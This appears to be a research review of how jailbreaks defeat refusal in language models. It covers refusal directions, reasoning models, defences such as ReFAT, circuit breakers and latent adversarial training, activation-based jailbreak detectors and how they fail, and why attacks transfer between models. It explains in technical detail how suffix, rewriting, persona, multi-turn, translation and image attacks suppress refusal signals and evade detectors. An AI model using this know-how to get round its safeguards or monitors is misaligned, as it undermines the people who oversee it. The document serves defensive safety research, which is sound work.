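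Two exploratory experiments posted on an online forum suggest that style and topic also affect these directions. In one, which used 80 sentences and nine models, a sentence's position along the direction depended far more on whether it was a command or a statement than on whether its content was harmful. But this direction came from pairs of refusing and agreeing phrases, not from harmful and harmless requests, so the result may not apply to the usual refusal direction. The other experiment used one model and five topics, with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each. Weapons and cybercrime had similar directions, as did self-harm, privacy and fraud, but the similarity between the two groups was only about 0.32 to 0.37. With so few prompts, differences in wording could explain much of this pattern.

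### Models that reason before answering

In a model that writes out its reasoning, the decision to refuse can form after the prompt ends. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models. They generated five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain, then scored how far each answer complied. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same chain, so the prompt alone did not determine how far the model complied.

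Models differed in how early their reasoning determined whether they complied. On a sample of prompts where the reasoning made the most difference, the first sentence written by a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 often determined whether it complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome was settled more gradually.

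Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted refusal directions from these reasoning models. Removing the directions increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in models that answer at once, and typically lowered performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction explains refusal less completely in these reasoning models.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that the refusal signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning in models with poor safety scores, but little or not at all in better-aligned models. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the signal dropped less and the models refused more often. A probe applied only at the end of the prompt would miss this failure.

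### Three readings of the evidence

All these results leave open whether jailbreaks share a cause. One reading is that they do, and that different prompts are just different routes to it, such as many ways of weakening the harm signal. Another is that several causes lead to the same last step, the failure to refuse. A third is that jailbreaks fall into a few clusters, each with its own mechanism and perhaps its own last step. These readings predict different results:

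| Reading | Probe for the cause, on a held-out family | Repairing one family's early change | Restoring refusal just before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, many routes | Works, if it ignores style | Stops every family | Stops every family |
| Several causes, one last step | Works only near the answer | Stops that family | Stops every family |
| A few clusters | Works within a cluster | Stops that cluster | Stops only clusters that fail there |

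The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that all jailbreaks share a single cause. Personas can leave the harm signal in place, while rewriting the request suppresses it, and GCG suffixes crowd out the request in a way that handwritten jailbreaks do not. Some vectors stop many types of jailbreak, but this doesn't show that the jailbreaks have the same cause, because the vectors would also work if the jailbreaks shared only their last step.

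Most of the results fit an explanation in which several causes lead to the same last step. This explains why different directions can all increase refusal, and why Kirch and colleagues could change compliance on plain requests with probes that transferred poorly. The main difficulty is PAIR, which succeeded while the refusal direction was still active. Reasoning models also complicate this explanation, because the last step can come at different points in their reasoning.

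The causes may form clusters. That would explain why some of Kirch and colleagues' probes did well on a held-out attack method while others did worse than guessing, although problems with style and scoring could produce the same pattern. In the *NeuroBreak* case study, disabling one set of neurons weakened resistance to template attacks more than resistance to rewriting, which also suggests clusters.

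Any clusters may differ between training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared 150 small models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, and 0.811 when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data.

In the simplest single-cause explanation, each jailbreak template weakens a signal by a fixed amount and each request starts at a fixed level. The researchers in that study estimated both effects for 91 templates and 300 requests and subtracted them from the success rates. Models from the same run still agreed far more than models from different runs about which combinations of template and request worked unusually well or badly. The simple explanation does not predict such patterns, though some could arise because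 a success rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

Researchers could help separate these readings by repairing one change at a time. If they restored only the harm signal at the request, rewriting attacks should fail. Personas that never removed that signal should still work, unless the added signal overwhelmed whatever was blocking refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could extend this test to many attacks. For each successful jailbreak, the method searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the activations that makes the model refuse. Sorting jailbreaks by those sets would show whether they form a few clusters, and whether the clusters match the families that people recognise from the prompts.

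## Does a defence aimed at one mechanism stop other jailbreaks?

A defence can test whether many kinds of jailbreak share one mechanism. If they work by weakening the same refusal signal, a model that no longer depends on that signal should resist all of them, including kinds not used in its training. Protection against one kind may do little against the others if each works differently, and defences against image attacks often fail to transfer in this way.

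### Training a model to refuse without its refusal signal

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) built a defence on this prediction in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They calculated a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B by comparing average activations on 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. They then modified 400 harmful requests using four attack methods: GCG (optimised suffixes), PAIR (rewriting by another model), AutoDAN (evolved prompts) and a set of human-written templates. For each method, they averaged the change in activations over the successful attacks. In all three models, this change pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would explain in all but the earliest layers.

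To test whether a jailbreak's position along the direction causes it to succeed, the researchers reset that position to the average for the original requests. For example, if the original requests average 4 and a jailbreak has lowered the value to 1, the reset moves it back to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. All four attacks then succeeded far less often. Scores on general knowledge and open-ended questions hardly changed, so the models had not begun to refuse everything.

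This is a cleaner experiment than subtracting a jailbreak vector, because it restores only one signal, and only to its usual level. But it can't show whether different jailbreaks share a cause or only a last step.

The training method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the refusal signal while the model practises refusing. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, \text{signal removed})\right] - (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

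where y is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Yu and colleagues set q to 0.5, so the model had to refuse half the time without its most obvious evidence of harm. Because training changes the activations, they recalculated the direction every four steps. After training, the model runs normally.

They justified the method by arguing that removing the signal is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. As evidence, they compared the effect of the refusal direction with those of 99 random directions, and it ranked near the top. This is a weak test because random changes usually do little. A gradient search for the worst change would be a better comparison.

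The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Plain refusal training used the same data but never removed the signal. For the last column, the researchers removed the signal directly instead of using a prompt.

| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
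| Plain refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Plain refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Plain refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
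| ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

Much of the improvement against human-written templates came from plain refusal training. In Mistral, it cut their success rate from 72.9% to 15.3%, and in Gemma, ReFAT's removal of the refusal signal during training added nothing further. Removing the signal helped more against the other attacks. Compared with plain refusal training, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate by 53% to 79%, depending on the model, PAIR's by 50% to 70%, and AutoDAN's by 41% to 45%. The simplest interpretation is that a weakened refusal signal accounts for at least half of the successes of GCG and PAIR, which are very different kinds of attack, and for a smaller or less consistent share of the successes of AutoDAN and the templates.

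The result for PAIR is surprising, because *HARC* found that PAIR prompts succeed while the refusal direction is still active. The two findings may be compatible. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the end of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness, so Yu's "refusal feature" may partly be a harm signal.

ReFAT did little harm to the models' helpfulness or knowledge in the paper's tests. Compliance with harmless requests that sound risky went from 97.2% to 97.6% in Llama, from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral and from 89.2% to 88.7% in Gemma. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 in Gemma. However, the training data included 150 of these risky-sounding requests, and the test used 100 others from the same collection, so needless refusals could be more common on requests from outside it.

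None of the four attacks appeared in the training data, but they weren't fully held out either. Yu and colleagues had chosen the method because those same attacks weakened the refusal signal. The failures they show also suggest that the signal is incomplete, since the model was answering in another language or in slang, unlike the ordinary English instructions that defined the direction.

### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

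Two earlier defences also act on activations but make weaker assumptions about how jailbreaks work. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, left the refusal signal alone and targeted the activations that accompany a harmful answer. For harmful text, their training lowers

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(h_{\text{old}},\, h_{\text{new}}\right)\right)$$

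where h_old is the original model's activation and h_new is the retrained model's. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) gives a cosine of zero, and the loss stops pushing. The hope is that the model can no longer use the new activation to continue the harmful answer. A second part of the loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

Circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B. A Mistral model trained specifically against GCG was much more vulnerable to other families of attack. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to that model, but PAIR succeeded on 59.9%. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate on ordinary user conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. They worked best on kinds of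 harm close to those in the training data.

This is good evidence that the defence works, but weak evidence that the jailbreaks share a mechanism. All successful jailbreaks end in a harmful answer, so a method that blocks harmful answers could stop jailbreaks that have nothing else in common. Zou and colleagues present it as an advantage that the defence does not depend on the attack.

Latent adversarial training assumes even less. It applies the adversarial training of image classifiers to a language model's activations, by searching for the small change that best produces a harmful answer and then training the model to refuse despite it:

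$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(h+\delta,\, y_{\text{harmful}}), \qquad \min_\theta L(h+\delta^*,\, y_{\text{refusal}})$$

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied such changes at four layers and to the model's input embeddings. In Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3% and GCG's from 19.7% to 0.9%. But their version of plain refusal training, which also penalised harmful answers, cut GCG's success rate to 3.9% without these changes. The full method left compliance with harmless requests at 99.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3%.

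Yu and colleagues tested the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and the result complicates their own explanation. GCG worked on 9.1% of requests, compared with 27.1% for the original model and 13.3% after ReFAT. But removing the refusal signal directly still worked 45.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 53.3% for the original model. A model can become resistant to most suffixes while depending heavily on the refusal signal. Complete removal may be harsher than anything a suffix does, so the model might have learned to tolerate a partly weakened signal. Even so, success against GCG doesn't show that a defence protected the mechanism it was aimed at.

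PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against models trained with ReFAT and 20.7% of the time against those trained with latent adversarial training, which is some evidence that targeting this particular signal helps. Training with a random direction removed would be a more direct control.

### Later tests with several messages

The attacks in these evaluations mostly use a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers hold whole conversations with models protected by four defences, including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. The testers obtained harmful answers to more than 70% of requests, against defences that attacks in automated tests had beaten less than 10% of the time. On the three open models, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated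 attacks combined. This comparison can't separate the effect of using human testers from the effect of allowing more than one message. About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one message.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied why multi-turn jailbreaks work against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B. Automated attacks spread over several messages succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original model. Zou and colleagues had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-message attacks, though they used different requests and a different judge.

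Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained a probe to distinguish activations on harmful and harmless answers to single requests. It was 99.9% accurate on new examples of the same kind. When they applied it to harmful answers from five conversations in which a jailbreak had succeeded, it classified most of the text as harmless. It generally rated the same text as more harmful when they removed the earlier messages.

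The circuit-breaker method assumes that a harmful answer produces much the same activations however the attacker obtained it. These results are evidence against that assumption, so more training on single messages may not be enough. The detailed analysis covers only five conversations, all chosen because the attack had succeeded, so it can't establish what every attack of this kind does.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

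A detector is a less demanding test of a shared mechanism because it only has to recognise signs of it. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded activations from eight models on jailbreak and ordinary prompts, compressed them into 20 numbers per prompt, and trained a small classifier for each layer. The classifiers distinguished jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones well, even in early layers.

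They then used the classifiers to interrupt jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety mechanisms. The model skipped any layer whose classifier gave a probability above 70% that the prompt was a jailbreak. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 ordinary prompts. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 ordinary prompts.

The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. Both sets consisted mainly of personas and similar instructions, and neither included optimised suffixes or PAIR prompts, so the study did not test the defence on a family of attacks absent from training. It also counted incoherent output as a successful defence, and skipping layers can easily make output incoherent. Skipping an equal number of randomly chosen layers on the same jailbreaks would show whether the classifiers had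 found the layers that matter.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four internal detectors on four models and twelve attack families. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the probability that a detector ranks a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt. A detector can score well and still be of little use. On Llama-3-8B, a detector called MTK scored 0.918 for one family of suffix attacks but caught only 0.2% of them when the researchers set it to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. With a stricter limit of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

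False alarms also depended on where the harmless prompts came from. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold using a curated set of instructions, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, but MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

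MTK compares a prompt with stored examples, so Tehabsim and colleagues could change those examples to test whether learning about one jailbreak family helps with others. They replaced 200 of the 800 stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the suffix family. On Llama-3-8B, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for the suffix family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. This suggests that MTK was not detecting a trace common to all jailbreaks, because better examples of one family should then have helped with the rest, or at least done no harm. But MTK flags unusual patterns of similarity to its stored prompts, and may miss a common trace that another method could find.

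### What counts as held out?

Even new prompts can be too similar to the training data to test a probe well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Usually, a probe is trained on some prompts from every dataset and tested on the rest. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of ranking a malicious prompt above a harmless one fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the usual test overstated this score by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

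A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Since many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. Removing the directions that best identified the source slightly lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets instead of raising it, which suggests that those directions also carry some information about harm.

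Leaving out a dataset doesn't necessarily leave out a mechanism. Two datasets may contain the same kind of role play, which makes the test too easy, or differ in topic and formatting, which can make it too hard. The names of attack methods don't reliably identify mechanisms either. AutoDAN and human-written templates come from different sources, but both surround a request with persuasive text, and in the *NeuroBreak* case study they appeared to depend on some of the same neurons.

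### A fairer test of the mechanism

A defence can succeed by making a model more cautious about everything. If it cuts a held-out attack's success rate from 60% to 20% but also raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 15%, some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the proposed mechanism. The Llama model trained with ReFAT resisted GCG and PAIR much better than the one with ordinary refusal training, yet answered more harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached, which general caution does not explain well. But the researchers did not test harmless requests placed inside the same jailbreak templates, where excessive caution would be easiest to see.

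A defence's failure to stop an attack is just as hard to interpret. The training may have targeted the right signal but protected it only in English, or only in some layers. After ReFAT, removing the signal directly still worked on 10% to 21% of requests, so the models still partly depended on it. An attack that still works might exploit that dependence or use a different mechanism.

A better experiment would leave out one family of attacks at a time from every stage, including calculating the direction and choosing layers, training settings and thresholds. The remaining families should not closely resemble the missing one. A simple check is to train a word-counting classifier on the remaining attacks. If it readily recognises the missing family, that family's wording is too similar to the others' for a fair test.

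For each missing family, researchers could train three copies of a model on the same requests. One would be trained to refuse with the proposed signal removed, another with a random direction removed, and the third with nothing removed. The random change should disrupt refusal about as much as removing the signal does. Otherwise, the first copy would get harder training than the second. The researchers would then adjust the three copies until they refused the same number of harmless requests, including some in the style of the missing attack.

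Before testing the attack, they would remove the signal from each trained copy. If removing it still made the first copy stop refusing, the training would have failed to protect the mechanism, and the attack's success would be little evidence for or against the explanation. They would also measure how much each attack prompt weakened the signal in the original model. If the explanation is right, the first copy should do better than the other two mainly on the prompts that weakened the signal most. If it did equally well on prompts that left the signal intact, the benefit would have to come from something else.

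## Why do attacks transfer between models?

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial chatbot can prepare an attack on an open model and try it on the chatbot. If it works, the two models probably have something in common. The main accounts of adversarial examples disagree about what that is:

| Account | What the models share | When attacks should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Similar weights on the inputs | When one linear classifier approximates both models |
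| Non-robust features | Fragile patterns that predict the label | When both models learn the same patterns, however they store them |
| Superposition | Similar angles between feature directions | When both models also store the patterns in a similar arrangement |

Training several models on the same data from different starting weights would help distinguish between these explanations. If shared patterns are enough, attacks should transfer well between all of the models. If the arrangement matters, attacks should transfer better between models with more similar arrangements, as they did in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues. Linearity is harder to isolate, because shared patterns could also cause two models to have similar weights. Good transfer between models with unrelated gradients would be evidence against the linearity explanation.

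Some transfer is compatible with all three accounts. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, not just adversarial ones, so a change that moves an input well past one model's boundary will often cross another's too. But they also constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer, so two vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples.

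### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its activations generally can't unless the two models' activations line up. The argument starts with two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes an activation φ(x) and the score w·φ(x). The second rotates every activation and rotates w to match, so any change to the input has the same effect on both. A change δ added directly to the activation raises the first network's score by w·δ, but the second's by

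$$w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

where Q is the rotation that turns the second network's activations back into the first's. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first score rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically about 1% as large, and it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

"Shared geometry" therefore has two meanings. The superposition account requires only that the angles between features match across two models, and rotating the features preserves those angles. For an attack on activations to transfer, the directions themselves must match.

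The experiments mostly agree with the proof. Among ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones attacked. Changes to inner activations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. The attacks on language models fed optimised numbers into the model in place of words. These attacks rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose activations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but often transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

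Those 13 versions were near-copies that shared much more than their alignment, so the comparison doesn't show that alignment is the cause. A second measure of similarity, which ignores rotation, was above 0.99 for the near-copies but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. That fits the proof, which predicts that models that match only after a rotation should not share these attacks. A more direct test would be to estimate the rotation between two independent models, apply it to an attack and see whether the attack then works.

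### Images that jailbreak only one model

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text. In the common design, a vision network processes the picture and a small connector converts the result into activations for a language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 of these models. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision network or language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once did not help it transfer to other models.

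Attacks transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. One image raised the judged harmfulness of the attacked model's answers to 87.5%. On three models that differed only in having extra training data, the same image raised it from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Training the attacked model further gradually removed the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against eight near-copies of a target, it usually worked almost perfectly on the target. The exception was a target whose connector had gone through a separate first stage of training, which suggests that the connector affects transfer.

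*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* explains the failures by treating a picture as an attack on the language model's activations. After the connector, no two of the models it compared represented pictures in a similar way. Text attacks on the same kind of model did transfer, with success rates on new models ranging from 0% to 100%. Attacks that optimised the activations just after the connector, instead of the picture, also transferred. This is good evidence that the connector is an obstacle. But a picture is also an input, so the distinction between input and activation doesn't by itself predict which attacks will transfer, and in this case the prediction also requires knowing how the connector behaves.

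Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a different reason, that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10^104 possible values, while an image of the size they used has about 10^1,900,000. With so many possibilities, a search can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model or of a group of eight.

Later work supports this explanation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single image optimised against one model can jailbreak others, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting. The 2024 result therefore shows the limits of one search method, as Schaeffer and colleagues had said it might, not that vision-language models are immune in general.

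### Which language models share jailbreaks?

For text, the broadest comparison comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. If G and G′ are the two models' lists of these neighbour links, the similarity is

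$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

or the number of links on both lists divided by the number on either. If two models agree on 44 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. The measure ignores rotation, and because the prompts are harmless, it should depend little on how a model refuses.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had poor transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. However, similar models often come from the same developer and may share training data and safety methods.

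Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitator's own refusals of harmful instructions. In the largest of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had not been trained on that model's answers to harmful requests.

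This is the best evidence here that similarity causes transfer, but the imitator's practice at refusing could also explain some of the improvement. If that practice made the imitator harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong on it, and those would tend to work better on any model. Testing the same prompts on an unrelated third model would show how much of the improvement came from imitation. The timing also fits imperfectly, because similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern.

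Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in models' representations, not just gaps in safety training. The experiment doesn't settle this, because two models with similar representations may also generalise in similar ways from safety training, and so have similar gaps.

Similarity between models can't alone explain why transfer is often better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes optimised on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. They also studied transfer between prompts within the same model, testing 10,000 suffixes per model on prompts the suffixes weren't made for. A push away from the refusal direction was the best predictor of success in three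 of the four models, while similarity in meaning between the original and new prompts predicted little. The push also predicted transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to reveal a pattern.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that models from separate pretraining runs are vulnerable to different jailbreaks even when the data are the same. Changing the data as well lowered the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities only slightly, from 0.811 to 0.779. Repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order gave a correlation of 0.844, well below the 0.98 for models built on a single run. Small numerical differences during training were therefore enough to change which prompts worked. The data had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about half the variation between models.

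These results count against the simplest shared-data account, in which training on the same data is enough to give models the same weaknesses. They fit the idea that arrangement matters, although the correlations don't identify what differs between runs. The correlation of 0.779 is also still high. Some of that agreement may come from the design and safety training that all the models shared, or from patterns that appear in different collections of text. The largest models had only a billion parameters, so the relative importance of these factors could differ in commercial systems.

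Evidence from deployed systems is less controlled. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition to attack AI agents. It reports that attacks often transferred between models and infers that the models share vulnerabilities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a similar competition and notes that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the measured transfer.

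### Are jailbreaks and image attacks one phenomenon?

Jailbreaks and image attacks both transfer between models, and both have universal versions that work on many inputs. These similarities are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they seem. Two models that compute nearly the same function will share almost every weakness, whatever its cause, so transfer is better evidence of how similar the models are than of why they fail. Universal attacks can also have different causes. One change to the pixels may work on many pictures because the network is nearly linear around them, while one role-play template may work on many requests because refusing any of them depends on the same mechanism.

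Image attacks and jailbreaks also both exploit a model's sensitivity to particular directions. In image attacks, these directions are combinations of pixels, and an attacker can take a small step along them. In jailbreaks, they are in the model's activations, and an attacker who can only write text must find words that produce the required shift. Words change in discrete steps, and the change doesn't have to be hard to notice.

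Another difference is that developers train refusal into a model that could already answer. As Wei and colleagues point out, a jailbreak therefore draws on an existing ability instead of causing an error.

The accounts of image attacks carry over unevenly:

- High-dimensional geometry carries over least well, because it explains why errors lie a short distance away, and a jailbreak can be as long as the attacker likes.
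- Linearity could apply inside the model, where many small contributions may add up along a refusal direction, but its formula for the worst change to an input has no direct equivalent for text.
- Non-robust features carry over more naturally. If blunt wording predicts harm in the safety data, a model may learn to refuse blunt wording, and an attacker can reverse that pattern by rephrasing. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) extends the account in a related way, arguing that adversarial suffixes may contain meaningful features. To test the role of safety data, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different safety data and check whether different jailbreaks then work.
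- Superposition could carry over if other features overlap with the directions a model uses to represent harm or decide on refusal.

Researchers can compare image and text attacks directly in vision-language models, because either kind can make the same model fail. Schaeffer and colleagues propose checking whether both exploit the same circuits. Activation patching could test this. If restoring the normal activations of the same few components stopped both attacks, while restoring others stopped neither, both attacks would work at least partly through those components.

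### Has anyone tested superposition as a cause of jailbreaks?

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, come close, with a theory of why a model might refuse a request in English but answer its translation. They assume that the model refuses when a reading along some direction u exceeds a threshold. Translation leaves the harm unchanged but alters the features that represent language. If the columns of W_B are the directions of those features and c is the change in their strengths, the reading changes by

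$$u \cdot (W_B\, c)$$

Translating a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it through interference, the same mechanism as in the account of image attacks. Suppose the model represents harm along the direction (1, 0), measures it along that same direction, and refuses when the reading is above 0.5. An English request with a harm strength of 1 gives a reading of 1, so the model refuses. If translating the request adds a language feature of strength 1 along (−0.6, 0.8), the activation becomes (0.4, 0.8), the reading falls to 0.4, and the model answers.

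Reading along (1, 0.75) instead would give 1 for both versions, so the failure here comes from how the model reads the activation. If the language feature pointed almost exactly opposite to harm, correcting the failure would require a much longer reading vector, which would amplify any noise. If a second language feature lay along (0, 1), no direction could detect harm and ignore both language features. Aziz and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction from widely used languages still works in others, which suggests that many real failures can be corrected by changing the reading direction.

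Most of Ahnouch and Elaachak's tests use artificial data, where the theory predicted well how much a new reading direction could help. They also tested one real multilingual encoder, a model that represents text but doesn't answer requests. The exact correction made results worse on new examples, while a milder one did not. These tests support the mathematics, but they don't show that interference makes chatbots answer translated requests.

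They also trained toy networks that showed a limit of Gorton and Lewis's measure of superposition, the number of features per dimension. When all features mattered equally, this measure explained 82% of the variation in damage from attacks. When they added networks in which some features mattered more than others, it explained only 11%. Important features shared their directions less with other features, so the average no longer reflected how exposed each feature was.

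For a language model, the relevant quantity is the overlap between particular features and the directions used for harm and refusal, not total superposition. To test whether this overlap makes attacks succeed, researchers could reduce it without training on any jailbreaks, then measure whether translated requests, role play and optimised suffixes all succeed less often. If only translated requests failed more often, interference from language features would explain those attacks, but the others would need a separate explanation.
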